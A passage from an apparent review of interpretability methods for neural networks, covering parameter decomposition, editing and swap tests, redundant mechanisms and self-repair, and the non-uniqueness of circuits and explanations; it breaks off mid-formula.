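If merging is the whole explanation, each of the 77 should behave on the two prompts like a sum of subcomponents from the full decomposition. This is worth checking because a match would connect the targeted parts to ones found independently on much more data, though both decompositions could still be wrong in the same way.

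### From agreement to truth

Two runs can agree because both found the network's mechanism, or because the losses, data and architecture they share favour the same wrong answer. Merging is one concrete way the second could happen.

Consider a target input $x$ for which the decomposition stores the matrix's output in a single part. Its output direction has to be $U = Wx$, assuming we scale $V$ so that $V^\top x = 1$. On an ordinary input $a$, ablating the part changes the matrix's output by $U(V^\top a)$. If the part counts as unneeded on ordinary text, training should favour the $V$ that makes $(V^\top a)^2$ smallest on average. There is exactly one such direction:

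$$V = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}x}{x^\top \Sigma^{-1}x},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $aa^\top$ over ordinary inputs, provided that these vary in every direction. This simplifies the real objective, which measures changes at the network's final output, but it shows why random starts needn't matter.

For example, if the target is $(1, 1)$ and the two numbers are uncorrelated on ordinary inputs, with average squares of 4 and 1, the formula gives $V = (0.2, 0.8)$. If the network has one mechanism that reads the first number and another that reads the second, this part matches neither. Yet every run would find it, so the similarity between seeds would be perfect.

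The nested-target check has the same weakness. A lookup table with one part for each distinct input to each matrix would contain 117 parts for the two prompts. (The query, key and value matrices in the first block receive only four distinct inputs, because "as" gives them the same input in both prompts.) Both prompts would use 27 of the 117 parts, and the rest would divide evenly between them. Decomposing each prompt separately would produce much the same parts. The actual decomposition has 77 parts, at least 32 of them shared, so it isn't exactly this table, but it is close enough that passing the nested-target check can't rule out something similar.

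Agreement across seeds is also a poor way to compare methods. In tests by Bushnaq and colleagues, transcoders trained to imitate each layer's activations reached a similarity of 0.81 across seeds, far higher than VPD. When the transcoders were trained to match the network's final output, as VPD is, similarity fell to 0.44. The per-layer transcoders also split features the most when given more units. A method can therefore find similar units from every random start even if its units change when the researcher gives it more of them.

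Disagreement between runs can be equally misleading. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found this for sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and counted a feature as present in another run if some feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features came back nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did.

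Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the unstable features from their directions in one run, and it worked about as well in other runs, so these features weren't simply noise. Together, they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, even though their individual directions changed. In a synthetic model with known features, the autoencoders likewise recovered a low-dimensional region but split it differently from run to run.

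The identity matrix in the five-feature toy network has the same kind of freedom, but the evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut. The unstable features had an effective rank of about 60% of the space's dimensions, and two unrelated regions that large would overlap a good deal anyway. The classifier's transfer between runs is better evidence than the overlap.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that grouping VPD's subcomponents into larger components raises similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. If arbitrary splits caused most of the disagreement, grouping should have removed much of it. This suggests that the disagreement has another main cause, although they say they didn't tune the grouping method carefully.

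They also question whether there is a single correct decomposition. Neural networks may learn well partly because so many settings of their weights work, and there could similarly be many equally good decompositions, all of them faithful. They consider mechanistic faithfulness a more important goal than consistency across seeds. If they are right, low agreement wouldn't show that a decomposition is false, but we could claim only to have found one valid description, not *the* mechanism.

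### Editing as a test

Editing the network can provide evidence about a decomposition without comparing runs. Goodfire, the company where much of the work on VPD took place, reasons that if subcomponents isolate a model's true mechanisms, they should allow clean, targeted changes. A failed edit therefore counts against a decomposition, but a successful one is weaker evidence in its favour, because other directions in the weights might allow the same change.

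Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with the full decomposition of the four-block model. They took a subcomponent active at the start of emoticons and added the direction for the letter "o" to its $U$ vector, so that the model predicted surprised faces. They say they cherry-picked the example, because the model seemed to have only a few subcomponents devoted to predicting emotions.

Vigouroux and Sharkey compared two decompositions of the 12-block model on the two import prompts. One used the targeted method and found 248 subcomponents. The other, which they call naive, was fitted to the prompts alone, without ordinary text or a remainder component. Both reproduced the model's outputs on the prompts.

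They then removed each subcomponent from the model in turn and measured how much the predictions changed, both on the prompts and on more than 100,000 tokens of general text that didn't contain the prompts. For general text they used the 99th percentile of the KL divergence, which only one token in a hundred exceeds. Removing any subcomponent of the naive decomposition caused heavy damage on general text, as one would expect if the subcomponents' input directions are arbitrary outside the target data.

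The GPT-2 experiment on two athletes also used no ordinary text, but its edits left unrelated sentences largely unaffected. This may be because those edits removed only what the original matrix contained along the chosen directions, whereas subtracting a whole subcomponent also subtracts its arbitrary weights.

In the targeted decomposition, some subcomponents mattered only for "numpy", some only for "pandas" and some for both. A few in the shared group were also active on a lot of other text, such as those that respond to the beginning of every line. Removing the subcomponents specific to one library completely suppressed its abbreviation. Predictions on other text stayed almost the same, with a KL divergence below 0.01. (Erasing a fact this way could fail if the decomposition had missed a redundant copy.)

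The low side effects are useful for editing, but training on the non-target batches partly optimised for them. The erasure test shows that side effects also stay low on text outside the training batches. It doesn't separately show that the model stores the abbreviations in the erased parts.

They obtained similarly selective effects with a broader target, the CSS code in the Pile. That decomposition of the four-block model has 1,638 subcomponents, many of which also serve other text, so they couldn't remove them all. Instead, they selected those that were often active on CSS and rarely on general text. Removing these one at a time made predictions worse on CSS and left other languages unchanged. One subcomponent responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. The selection step guaranteed some of this specificity, but such narrow parts are still notable in so small a model.

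### Swapping np and pd

Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried swapping the $U$ vectors of a "numpy" part and a "pandas" part, a change that training hadn't optimised for. The swap should make the model complete each import with the other's abbreviation.

The vectors need rescaling first, because the two parts may read numbers of different sizes. If $x_n$ and $x_p$ are the activations on the two prompts, the "numpy" part should receive

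$$U_n' = U_p\,\frac{V_p^\top x_p}{V_n^\top x_n}.$$

On the "numpy" prompt, the "numpy" part then writes exactly what the "pandas" part used to write on the "pandas" prompt. The "pandas" part gets the reverse change, so on its own prompt it writes what the "numpy" part used to write on the "numpy" prompt.

They tried this on two pairs in block 9. One is in the attention layer's value matrix and copies information from the library's name to "as". The other is in the second matrix of the MLP. The edited models predicted "pd" after "import numpy as" and "np" after "import pandas as", including in natural code. On most tokens of general text, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1, even where the model had predicted "np" or "pd" in unrelated contexts.

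They tried only these two pairs, so they didn't select the successes from a longer list of attempts. But they chose pairs that looked promising beforehand, and two cases can't show how often such swaps would work.

They call the swap a stricter test of mechanistic faithfulness, because the decomposition was never trained to pass it. It is stricter than reconstruction, but invented parts can pass it too. Suppose the last layer receives four numbers, and its original weights give zero weight to the first two and use the third and fourth as the scores for "np" and "pd". The input is $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ on the "numpy" prompt and $(0, 1, 0, 1)$ on the "pandas" prompt.

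A false decomposition could contain one part that reads the first number and writes the score for "np", and another that reads the second number and writes the score for "pd". The original layer never uses either number.

| Edit to the original weights | Scores for (np, pd) on "numpy" | Scores for (np, pd) on "pandas" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Subtract the false "np" part | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
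| Swap the outputs of the two false parts | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Subtracting the false part erases "np" and leaves "pd" unchanged, and swapping the outputs exchanges the two answers perfectly. Both edits work because they add new weights to the layer. The edit used on GPT-2 would change nothing here because the original weights from the first two numbers are zero.

A successful swap therefore shows that the $V$ vectors distinguish the prompts and that later layers respond to the $U$ vectors as expected, but not that the original weights connect that $V$ to that $U$. In the 12-block model, the swap in the value matrix is more convincing because the rest of the network still had to turn the part's output into the right abbreviation. Repeating the swaps with parts from the naive decomposition would help show how much the result depends on finding the right parts. Measuring how strongly the original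 matrix maps each $V$ to its $U$ would test the connection directly.

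## Redundant mechanisms that a decomposition leaves out

A part that the original network uses may be only one of several that do the same job. A decomposition that includes only one of them is true but incomplete. The minimality loss encourages this because, when either of two mechanisms would be enough, keeping one gives a lower loss than keeping both.

### Two mechanisms and a saturated softmax

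A language model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The softmax is saturated when one score is so far above the others that its probability is close to 1 and raising the score further changes almost nothing. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that a saturated softmax acts as an OR gate, so if two mechanisms both raise the correct token's score, the output is correct when either is on. The same can happen in an attention layer, which uses a softmax to distribute attention.

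For example, let there be two possible tokens, and let mechanisms A and B each raise the score of the correct one by 6.

| Mechanisms on | Probability of the correct token | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.999994 | 0 |
| A or B alone | 0.9975 | 0.0024 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.69 |

If each mechanism is a single subcomponent, leaving one out lowers the total causal importance from 2 to 1 and raises the KL divergence by at most 0.0024. This lowers the total loss whenever the weight on minimality is more than 0.0024 times the weight on reconstruction. In one of the runs by Vigouroux and Sharkey, the minimality weight peaked at 0.003 and fell to 0.0003 by the end, while the main reconstruction losses had a weight of 1. So by the end of training, keeping B might give a lower total loss than leaving it out. But if each mechanism raised the score by 10, leaving one out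 would raise the KL divergence by only about 0.00005, and leaving B out would lower the total loss even at the lowest minimality weight. Leaving out a mechanism made of several subcomponents reduces the minimality loss further, because each subcomponent adds to it.

Adversarial ablation doesn't prevent a decomposition from leaving out a redundant mechanism. Two redundant parts, A and B, are the reverse of parts that cancel, because removing either one is harmless but removing both is not. As long as A stays on, B can take any mask without noticeable damage, so a decomposition that leaves out B still satisfies the rule of Bushnaq and colleagues that every set containing the important parts must be sufficient.

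The decomposition would satisfy the rule equally well with B in place of A, so the choice is arbitrary. Two runs could therefore each find a real mechanism and still disagree. Vigouroux and Sharkey list five reasons for differences between runs, and this is another.

Methods that search for circuits among a network's existing connections have the same problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output contains only one connection from each OR gate. Which connection is kept depends on the search order in one method and on the initial mask values in another.

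To detect redundant connections, Chen and colleagues run the test in both directions. The usual direction starts with the intact network and corrupts one connection at a time, which reveals little at an OR gate because the other connection still works. The opposite direction starts with a corrupted input and restores one connection at a time. Restoring either one brings the answer back, so the test detects both. Combining the two directions produced circuits that varied less across random seeds than those from the usual direction alone.

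### A model trained to copy twice

Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small model with known redundancy to see whether their targeted method would leave out part of it. The model takes a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign and has to output the same number. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear projection that every signal must pass through.

During training, the contribution of each of the two attention layers was dropped with probability 0.4, but at least one was always kept. More than half the time, a single layer had to do the copying alone, so both layers learned to do it, and either is enough when both are present. The final projection has no substitute, so it serves as a comparison.

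Their test for a missing mechanism removes one subcomponent $X$ from two different backgrounds. One is the full model, and the other is the bare circuit, which contains only the active subcomponents from the decomposition. For a background $B$, they measure how much the removal increases the divergence from the original output $f$:

$$I_X(B) = \big\langle D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\,\|\,f_{B \setminus X}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\,\|\,f_B)\big\rangle,$$

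where the angle brackets denote the average over inputs on which $X$ is active. If the full model contains a substitute for $X$ that the decomposition left out, removing $X$ should do more damage in the bare circuit than in the full model. In the two-token example, removing A from the full model increases the divergence by 0.0024. Removing it from a circuit that contains only A increases the divergence by about 0.69. If the circuit contained both mechanisms, the increase would be 0.0024 in each case.

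The comparison works reliably only under two conditions:

- Removing the part from the full model must do almost no damage. Otherwise the model goes off the rails, and the size of the divergence no longer means much.
- Removing it from the bare circuit must do measurable damage.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's test requires an increase below 0.1 in the full model and above 0.2 in the circuit. They call the test coarse because only a small fraction of subcomponents can meet both conditions. It can easily miss a substitute that makes up for only part of the damage.

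The test can also flag a part that has no single substitute. If a dozen unrelated parts each raised the correct score by 0.5 in place of mechanism B, the numbers for A would be the same. A flag therefore shows that something outside the circuit can compensate for the part, but not that a second mechanism does the same job.

In the copying model, the test flagged many attention subcomponents. The decomposition had in fact left out much of the redundant mechanism, even though it was trained with adversarial ablation.

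The decomposition of the 12-block model on the two Python import prompts gave a better result, as the test detected no missing relevant computation. But the test had little usable data, because many subcomponents failed the first condition and, for "numpy", the damage was often larger in the full model than in the circuit.

The successful erasure of "np" and "pd" from the same model is stronger evidence, because a full substitute in the remainder component would have preserved the abbreviation, at least on that prompt.

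### The parts that process CSS

The third decomposition they tested, of the four-block model on CSS code, had a much broader target. They removed the comments from the code because comments would have brought in the mechanisms the model uses for ordinary English.

| | CSS decomposition | Full decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents available | 6,584 | 38,912 |
| Subcomponents in use | 1,638 | 9,972 |
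| Average active per position | 89.6 | 205 |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 400,000 |

The smaller size and shorter training largely explain why the CSS run needed about 7% of the full decomposition's computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey also report that the CSS decomposition reconstructs at least as accurately as the full one, with an average KL divergence of 0.45 under adversarial masks. However, the two columns describe different tasks. CSS is narrower than the full range of text, so it should need fewer parts at each position.

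To check that the 1,638 subcomponents are enough for CSS, the researchers ran a model with nothing else in the decomposed matrices. On CSS, its KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6, so tokens drawn from the original's predictions kept, as a geometric average, about 55% of their probability. On English and every other programming language they tried, the divergence was 2 or more, which leaves at most 14%. The restricted model mostly predicted a single word there, "the" in English and "count" in Python.

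Some of the subcomponents have clear roles. One helps predict units such as "px" and "em" after a number. Another helps predict the hyphen inside CSS keywords, and is also active in HTML and Python files that contain snippets of CSS.

The CSS-only model shows that the recovered parts can perform much of the CSS task alone, but not that they are the only parts that perform it. A circuit with one of two redundant mechanisms would pass this check just as well as a circuit with both. The collapse in performance on other languages doesn't rule out a missing mechanism either, because the method is designed to move parts that CSS doesn't need into the remainder component.

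The redundancy test did flag some subcomponents here, which Vigouroux and Sharkey treat as preliminary evidence that the CSS decomposition misses redundant mechanisms. They don't give counts, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

The broad target looks worse than the narrow one, which is a little surprising. More varied data should make a redundant mechanism less likely to be left out, because the decomposition has to keep it if even a few target inputs need it. One possible explanation is that the CSS decomposition has over six times as many subcomponents as the import decomposition, so the test has more chances to find one that meets both conditions.

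A full decomposition has the same problem on each individual input, where it may mark only one of two redundant mechanisms as important. But if some other input needs the other mechanism, the decomposition will usually have subcomponents for it too, so a researcher could still find them. In a targeted decomposition, a mechanism that no target input needs becomes part of the remainder component, along with everything else.

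### Self-repair in language models

The copying model is redundant because of how it was trained. Ordinary language models also compensate for damage, even though no layer is missing in normal use. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is disabled while a model recalls a fact, another layer increases its effect, which researchers call self-repair.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair as the difference between a part's direct contribution to a score and how much the score drops when that part is removed. If an attention head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

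The best-documented case of redundancy is in the smallest GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to predict "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for copying the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and Mary's lead over John fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

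Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part if one examines each part separately in the intact model. They therefore compare the damage from removing a head before and after removing the main heads. This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

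They then added the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. This narrowed the gap between how the circuit and the full model respond to losing the main heads from 0.47 to 0.24. In eight other language models, additions chosen this way worked better than random ones of the same size. The evidence beyond the GPT-2 example is weaker. Across several other mechanisms, the average rank correlation between the score and the measured repair was only 0.12.

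Parameter decomposition never makes this comparison, because its masked runs keep the important subcomponents on. Leaving out a dormant backup isn't really an error, because a part that does nothing until another part fails plays no role in how the intact network computes its answer. GPT-2's backups are a less clear case, because they already contribute something in the intact network.

Researchers still disagree about what self-repair is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that seem to compensate were already counteracting the main signal, rather than switching on after it is removed. Removing the signal also removes their counteracting effect. Suppose a main part adds 6 to a score and a later part always subtracts half of that, for a total of 3. Removing the main part then lowers the score by 3 instead of 6, even though no second part supplies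 the answer.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true or false. They varied the strength of the main signal instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak and then rise, whereas a counterweight should change steadily. Of 81 downstream parts, 68 responded reliably, and their responses were nearly linear. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

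This is good evidence that some apparent repair needs no backup. It doesn't show that self-repair has a single explanation, because the main experiments cover one task and the candidates were selected for writing words related to truth and falsehood. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds a mixture of causes in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. After ten heads that retrieve the answer were removed, the model recovered 0.97 points of the correct answer's lead. Weaker suppression by opposing heads accounted for 0.32 of this, and a response from the remaining components accounted for 0.51. That response could also include weaker suppression by opposing components that the analysis didn't identify.

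### Erasing knowledge

These distinctions matter most when someone wants to remove knowledge from a model. In the two-token example, if a researcher found only mechanism A and deleted it, the correct token would still have a probability of 99.75%. A dormant backup is as serious a problem, even though it plays no part in the original computation. A counterweight is much less concerning, because it doesn't contain a copy of the knowledge.

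Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that incomplete decompositions could compromise this kind of erasure, but they didn't try to erase a fact that a model is known to store twice. Checking an erasure only in the bare circuit would be a mistake, because deleting A there lowers the probability to 50% and seems to work. Testing the edited full model shows whether the erasure worked on the tested prompts, but it could miss a copy that the model uses only for other wordings.

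If the knowledge survives, one could decompose the edited model again on the same target data. With A gone, B is no longer redundant, so the reconstruction losses would force the new decomposition to include it. Repeating this until the model fails would uncover further copies, though each round requires another decomposition. It would also find dormant backups, which become active only after the main mechanism is removed. Gong and colleagues look for them only after removing the main heads for the same reason.

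## Small networks in which every explanation can be counted

In most of the cases so far, a shortage of inputs was at least part of the problem. Méloux and colleagues avoided this shortage by training small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions of two inputs, mainly XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Each function has only four possible input pairs, so one can test them all. The networks are also small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation and check each one against the usual criteria.

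They wanted to know whether those criteria leave only one explanation. Researchers often write as if there is only one. Méloux and colleagues collected phrases such as "discover the circuit" from well-known papers, but know of no earlier work on circuits that explicitly assumes uniqueness.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as an algorithm plus the places in the network where its steps happen. One can look for either first.

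In the circuit-first strategy, the researcher keeps some of the network's neurons and connections and removes the rest. Circuit error measures how well the remaining circuit replicates the behaviour. For a Boolean function, it can be the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. The researcher then interprets a successful circuit by assigning a logic gate to each neuron. To do this, the researcher chooses a boundary for each neuron and counts activity above it as 1 and below it as 0. The interpretation has mapping consistency if these 1s and 0s match the gates' outputs on every input.

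The algorithm-first strategy starts from a formula, for example

$$\mathrm{XOR}(A,B) = \mathrm{NAND}(A,B) \wedge \mathrm{OR}(A,B),$$

where NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and OR is 1 if at least one of them is. The researcher looks for neurons that hold the two intermediate values and tests them with interchange interventions, which copy a neuron's activity from one run into another. A test of the NAND neuron could go as follows:

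1. Run the network on a source input, (0, 0), and record the neuron's activity.
2. Run the network on a base input, (1, 1), but overwrite the neuron with the recorded activity.
3. Make the same change in the formula. NAND is 1 on the source and OR is 1 on the base, so the formula now gives 1.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 1.

XOR is 0 on both of these inputs, so copying the network's usual output on either one would never produce this answer.

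Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs of base $b$ and source $s$ for which the network and the formula agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = F_{v \leftarrow v(s)}(b)\big].$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $N$ the network, $F$ the formula, $h$ the neuron's activity and $v$ the intermediate value the neuron supposedly holds. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind this test, which is that a network implements an algorithm when the two have the same counterfactual behaviour, meaning that they respond the same way to changes in their intermediate values.

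IIA scores below 100% need careful interpretation, because even a neuron that has no effect on the output can score well above zero. Suppose someone proposes that such a neuron holds NAND. Overwriting the neuron never changes the network's answer, and replacing the NAND value in the formula leaves the formula's answer unchanged in 11 of the 16 pairs. The network and the formula therefore agree on those 11 pairs, which gives the neuron an IIA of 69%.

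### Fifty-nine circuits for one function

Méloux and colleagues list the results in full for one network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found more than one answer at every stage:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that reproduce XOR | 59 |
| Interpretations of all 59 circuits together | 114,230 |
| Interpretations of one small circuit | 24 |
| Formulas for XOR that fit the network, out of 56 candidates | 4 |
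| Placements of those four formulas in the network | 2, 2, 4 and 4 |

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a different explanation. The circuit with 24 interpretations is a good example because the paper lists all of them. It uses two neurons in the first layer, called P and Q here, two in the second layer, and the output.

Both P and Q are most active on (0, 0) and least active on (1, 1). With a low boundary, either neuron counts as 1 unless both inputs are 1, like a NAND gate. With a high boundary, it counts as 1 only when both inputs are 0, like a NOR gate. One can therefore call P the NAND and Q the NOR, or the other way round. The second-layer neurons also have two possible boundaries each, and three combinations of these work, which gives six different patterns of zeros and ones.

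Each pattern then has four interpretations, because some combinations of values never occur. Take a second-layer neuron that receives NAND and NOR:

| Inputs | NAND | NOR | Gate "NAND or NOR" | Gate "NAND only" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two gates differ only in the last row, which no input can produce, so even the complete data don't cover every state of the neurons. More inputs can't distinguish the gates, but an intervention could, by forcing the two neurons into the missing combination and recording the next neuron's output.

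The six patterns all arise because each neuron has to count as either on or off, while its activity falls into three bands: one for (0, 0), one for (1, 1) and one for the two mixed inputs. A description that allowed three values per neuron would cover all 24 interpretations at once and be closer to what the neurons do, but it would no longer be a logic formula.

### Four formulas or two

The four formulas that fit the network also overlap. One is the formula above, "NAND and OR", and another is "not (AND or NOR)", the same calculation with every intermediate value reversed. An interchange can't distinguish a value from its opposite, because the copied activity carries the same information under either name, so both formulas fit in the same places. Q encodes whether both inputs are 1, and either P or a third first-layer neuron, R, encodes whether at least one is.

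The other two formulas are also reversed versions of each other. They calculate XOR and then unnecessarily check again that at least one input is 1. They use both P and R, and either second-layer neuron can hold the intermediate XOR. If reversed versions count as the same, the four formulas become two, and their twelve placements become six.

The interchange test was stricter than mapping consistency here. Either P or Q could be the NAND under mapping consistency, but Q was the NAND in every placement that passed the interchange test. This rules out half of the 24 interpretations if they are meant to describe the full network and not only the circuit.

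The remaining real difference is where the computation is located. One explanation places "at least one input is 1" in P, and another places it in R. Both passed, so a researcher who found only the first and concluded that R is idle would be wrong.

### Larger networks and other tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the enumeration on networks trained on AND, OR, XOR and logical implication, running 100 experiments to compare the functions. They also varied the size of the network, the length of training, the amount of noise and the number of functions that one network had to learn. None of these changes made the explanations unique, including learning several functions at once, which might have been expected to help because shared neurons are then used for more than one function.

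Raw counts are a poor way to compare networks of different sizes. The search had no minimum for how much of the network a circuit must leave out, so the 59 circuits include large ones as well as small ones. A circuit that works with or without a certain neuron is counted twice, and ten neurons that could each be kept or dropped independently would turn one circuit into 1,024. A larger network could therefore have many more circuits without having more ways of computing XOR.

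Counting only the smallest circuits would avoid this, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many incompatible circuits remain in these experiments even after selecting for both accuracy and small size. The paper also notes that exhaustive searches find explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

Méloux and colleagues match the steps of an algorithm to neurons, while other researchers allow more flexible matches. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) argues that matching each step to a separate group of neurons is too restrictive, because one neuron can play several roles. It introduces a method that changes the basis of the activations and then looks for directions instead of groups of neurons.

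*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, one can match any network to any algorithm if the match can be any reversible function of a layer's activity. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activity in the hidden layers and that this activity can lead to every possible output.

The conditions suggest why this works. If every input leaves a different trace, a sufficiently powerful function can identify the input from its trace and calculate the algorithm's intermediate values itself. After an interchange, it can produce activity that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. This resembles the lookup table in parameter decomposition, but here the table is in the researcher's mapping rather than in the invented parts.

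The experiments support the proof. With non-linear mappings, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of over 80% on small networks with random weights, and 100% on randomly initialised language models on the task of choosing between two names, as in the sentence about Mary and John. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a network implements an algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids the problem, but there is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping could miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. But they found that the mapping needed for a perfect score became simpler as the language models trained, so its complexity may be informative even when the score is not.

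*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same method on randomised versions of a network and asking how often they score as well as the trained one. With $B$ randomised networks, of which $k$ score at least as high, the estimated p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. In one of the paper's tests, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of BERT, an older language model. They did much better than guessing on every layer, but their performance on each layer was not statistically distinguishable from performance on the same layer in 100 randomised copies.

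This comparison takes little compute and would reveal the perfect scores on random language models. It wouldn't show that an explanation is unique, because two incompatible explanations can both score better on the trained network than on random ones.

### Comparison with the any-subset ablation rule

Circuit error tests only the case where all unneeded parts are removed, so it is weaker than Bushnaq and colleagues' rule that those parts must be removable in any combination. Mapping consistency is weaker still, because it involves no ablation, and a neuron can hold the right value on every input without any later neuron using it.

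IIA is harder to rank, since it tests something else. A small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows where it is stronger. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs "A or B". Three circuits reproduce the output perfectly:

| Circuit | Zero circuit error | Passes the any-subset rule | Predicts interventions on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
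| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose $X$ is 0 and we force A to 1, the value it would have on the other input. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, so only the circuit with both neurons is left.

The any-subset rule can be stronger in other cases. Suppose a neuron has the same activity on every input and the network doesn't work without it. Ablating the neuron would show that it matters, but no interchange can, because copying its activity from one run to another changes nothing.

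The any-subset rule might remove some of the XOR network's 59 circuits, but it couldn't leave just one unless that one were the whole network. If a circuit passes, every larger circuit that contains it also passes, because there are fewer neurons left to ablate. The rule therefore also needs a preference for small circuits.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses to their results without choosing one. They suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for predicting or controlling a network, but that the lack of one is a problem for researchers who want to understand it. Those researchers could adopt stricter criteria or require an explanation to meet several at once. The paper also considers that a unique explanation may be unattainable, since several valid theories coexist in some sciences.

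Interventionism, a position in the philosophy of science, supports accepting several explanations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as the view that causal relationships are best understood through what would change if someone intervened on parts of the system. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, an interventionist sees no causal difference between them. This applies to two explanations that differ only in whether Q holds "both inputs are 1" or its opposite.

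*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a pragmatic position with stricter conditions. Researchers may choose which questions an explanation should answer, which forms of explanation to consider and how to measure error, but they have to declare these choices. The best explanation is then a matter of fact. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them. Asking fewer questions can't break a tie, because a candidate that answers every question correctly also answers any subset of them correctly.

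The argument for looking further is that a network contains particular mechanisms, regardless of how a researcher wants to use them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field as the study of explanations that are, among other things, causal, falsifiable and about real entities. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they add that good explanations should uncover a network's internal structures, and they develop criteria, called explanatory virtues, for comparing explanations. Simplicity, the most familiar of these virtues, would rightly rule out the two XOR formulas with the unnecessary final check.

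However, we can't use simplicity to choose between A and B in the copying network. Swapping the two neurons leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats the neurons alike must give A and B the same score. This is a weak objection to stricter criteria in general, because interventions show that both neurons do the copying, so neither circuit is the right answer. A tie between two small explanations can be a sign that each is incomplete.

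The copying network also shows a limit to the pragmatic position. Someone who learns that "A does the copying" can predict the output on every input, but deleting A would not stop the copying, so an explanation that is good enough for prediction can be useless for control. Accepting several explanations is reasonable only if each has passed the kind of intervention its users plan to make, and a circuit error of zero doesn't establish that.

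Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the competing explanations predict different results for some intervention. If they do, researchers can run it; otherwise, the difference is probably one of wording. Explanations that differ only about states the network never enters by itself, such as NAND at 0 while NOR is at 1, are harder to judge. An interventionist has to count this difference as real, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to know how the intact network computes XOR, for the same reason that leaving out a dormant backup isn't really an error.

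The choice also matters when someone files an explanation with a regulator instead of publishing it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts the result of Méloux and colleagues, varies seven defensible choices in the analysis, and follows their effects through to the regulatory statement. It concludes, in its title, that circuit-level evidence "does not survive defensible analytic variation". A regulator who receives one circuit cannot know how many others the same analysis could have produced. Reporting all of them would be more honest, but a list of 114,230 interpretations is unreadable unless someone first groups them by what they predict.

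## Several circuits for one task in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, as Méloux and colleagues did for networks with a handful of neurons. But one can find a circuit and then search for another that differs from it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this and found pairs of circuits that perform the same task with few connections in common. (They are a different group from the Chen, Yang and colleagues who studied OR gates.)

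They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge between two nodes means that the later one reads what the earlier one adds to the residual stream. Their search builds on DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. DiscoGP learns a score $l_e$ for each edge $e$, turns the scores into on-or-off masks, and sends zero along every edge that is off.

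### A search that penalises overlap

The search minimises

$$L_F + \lambda_S L_S + \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_O L_O(R),$$

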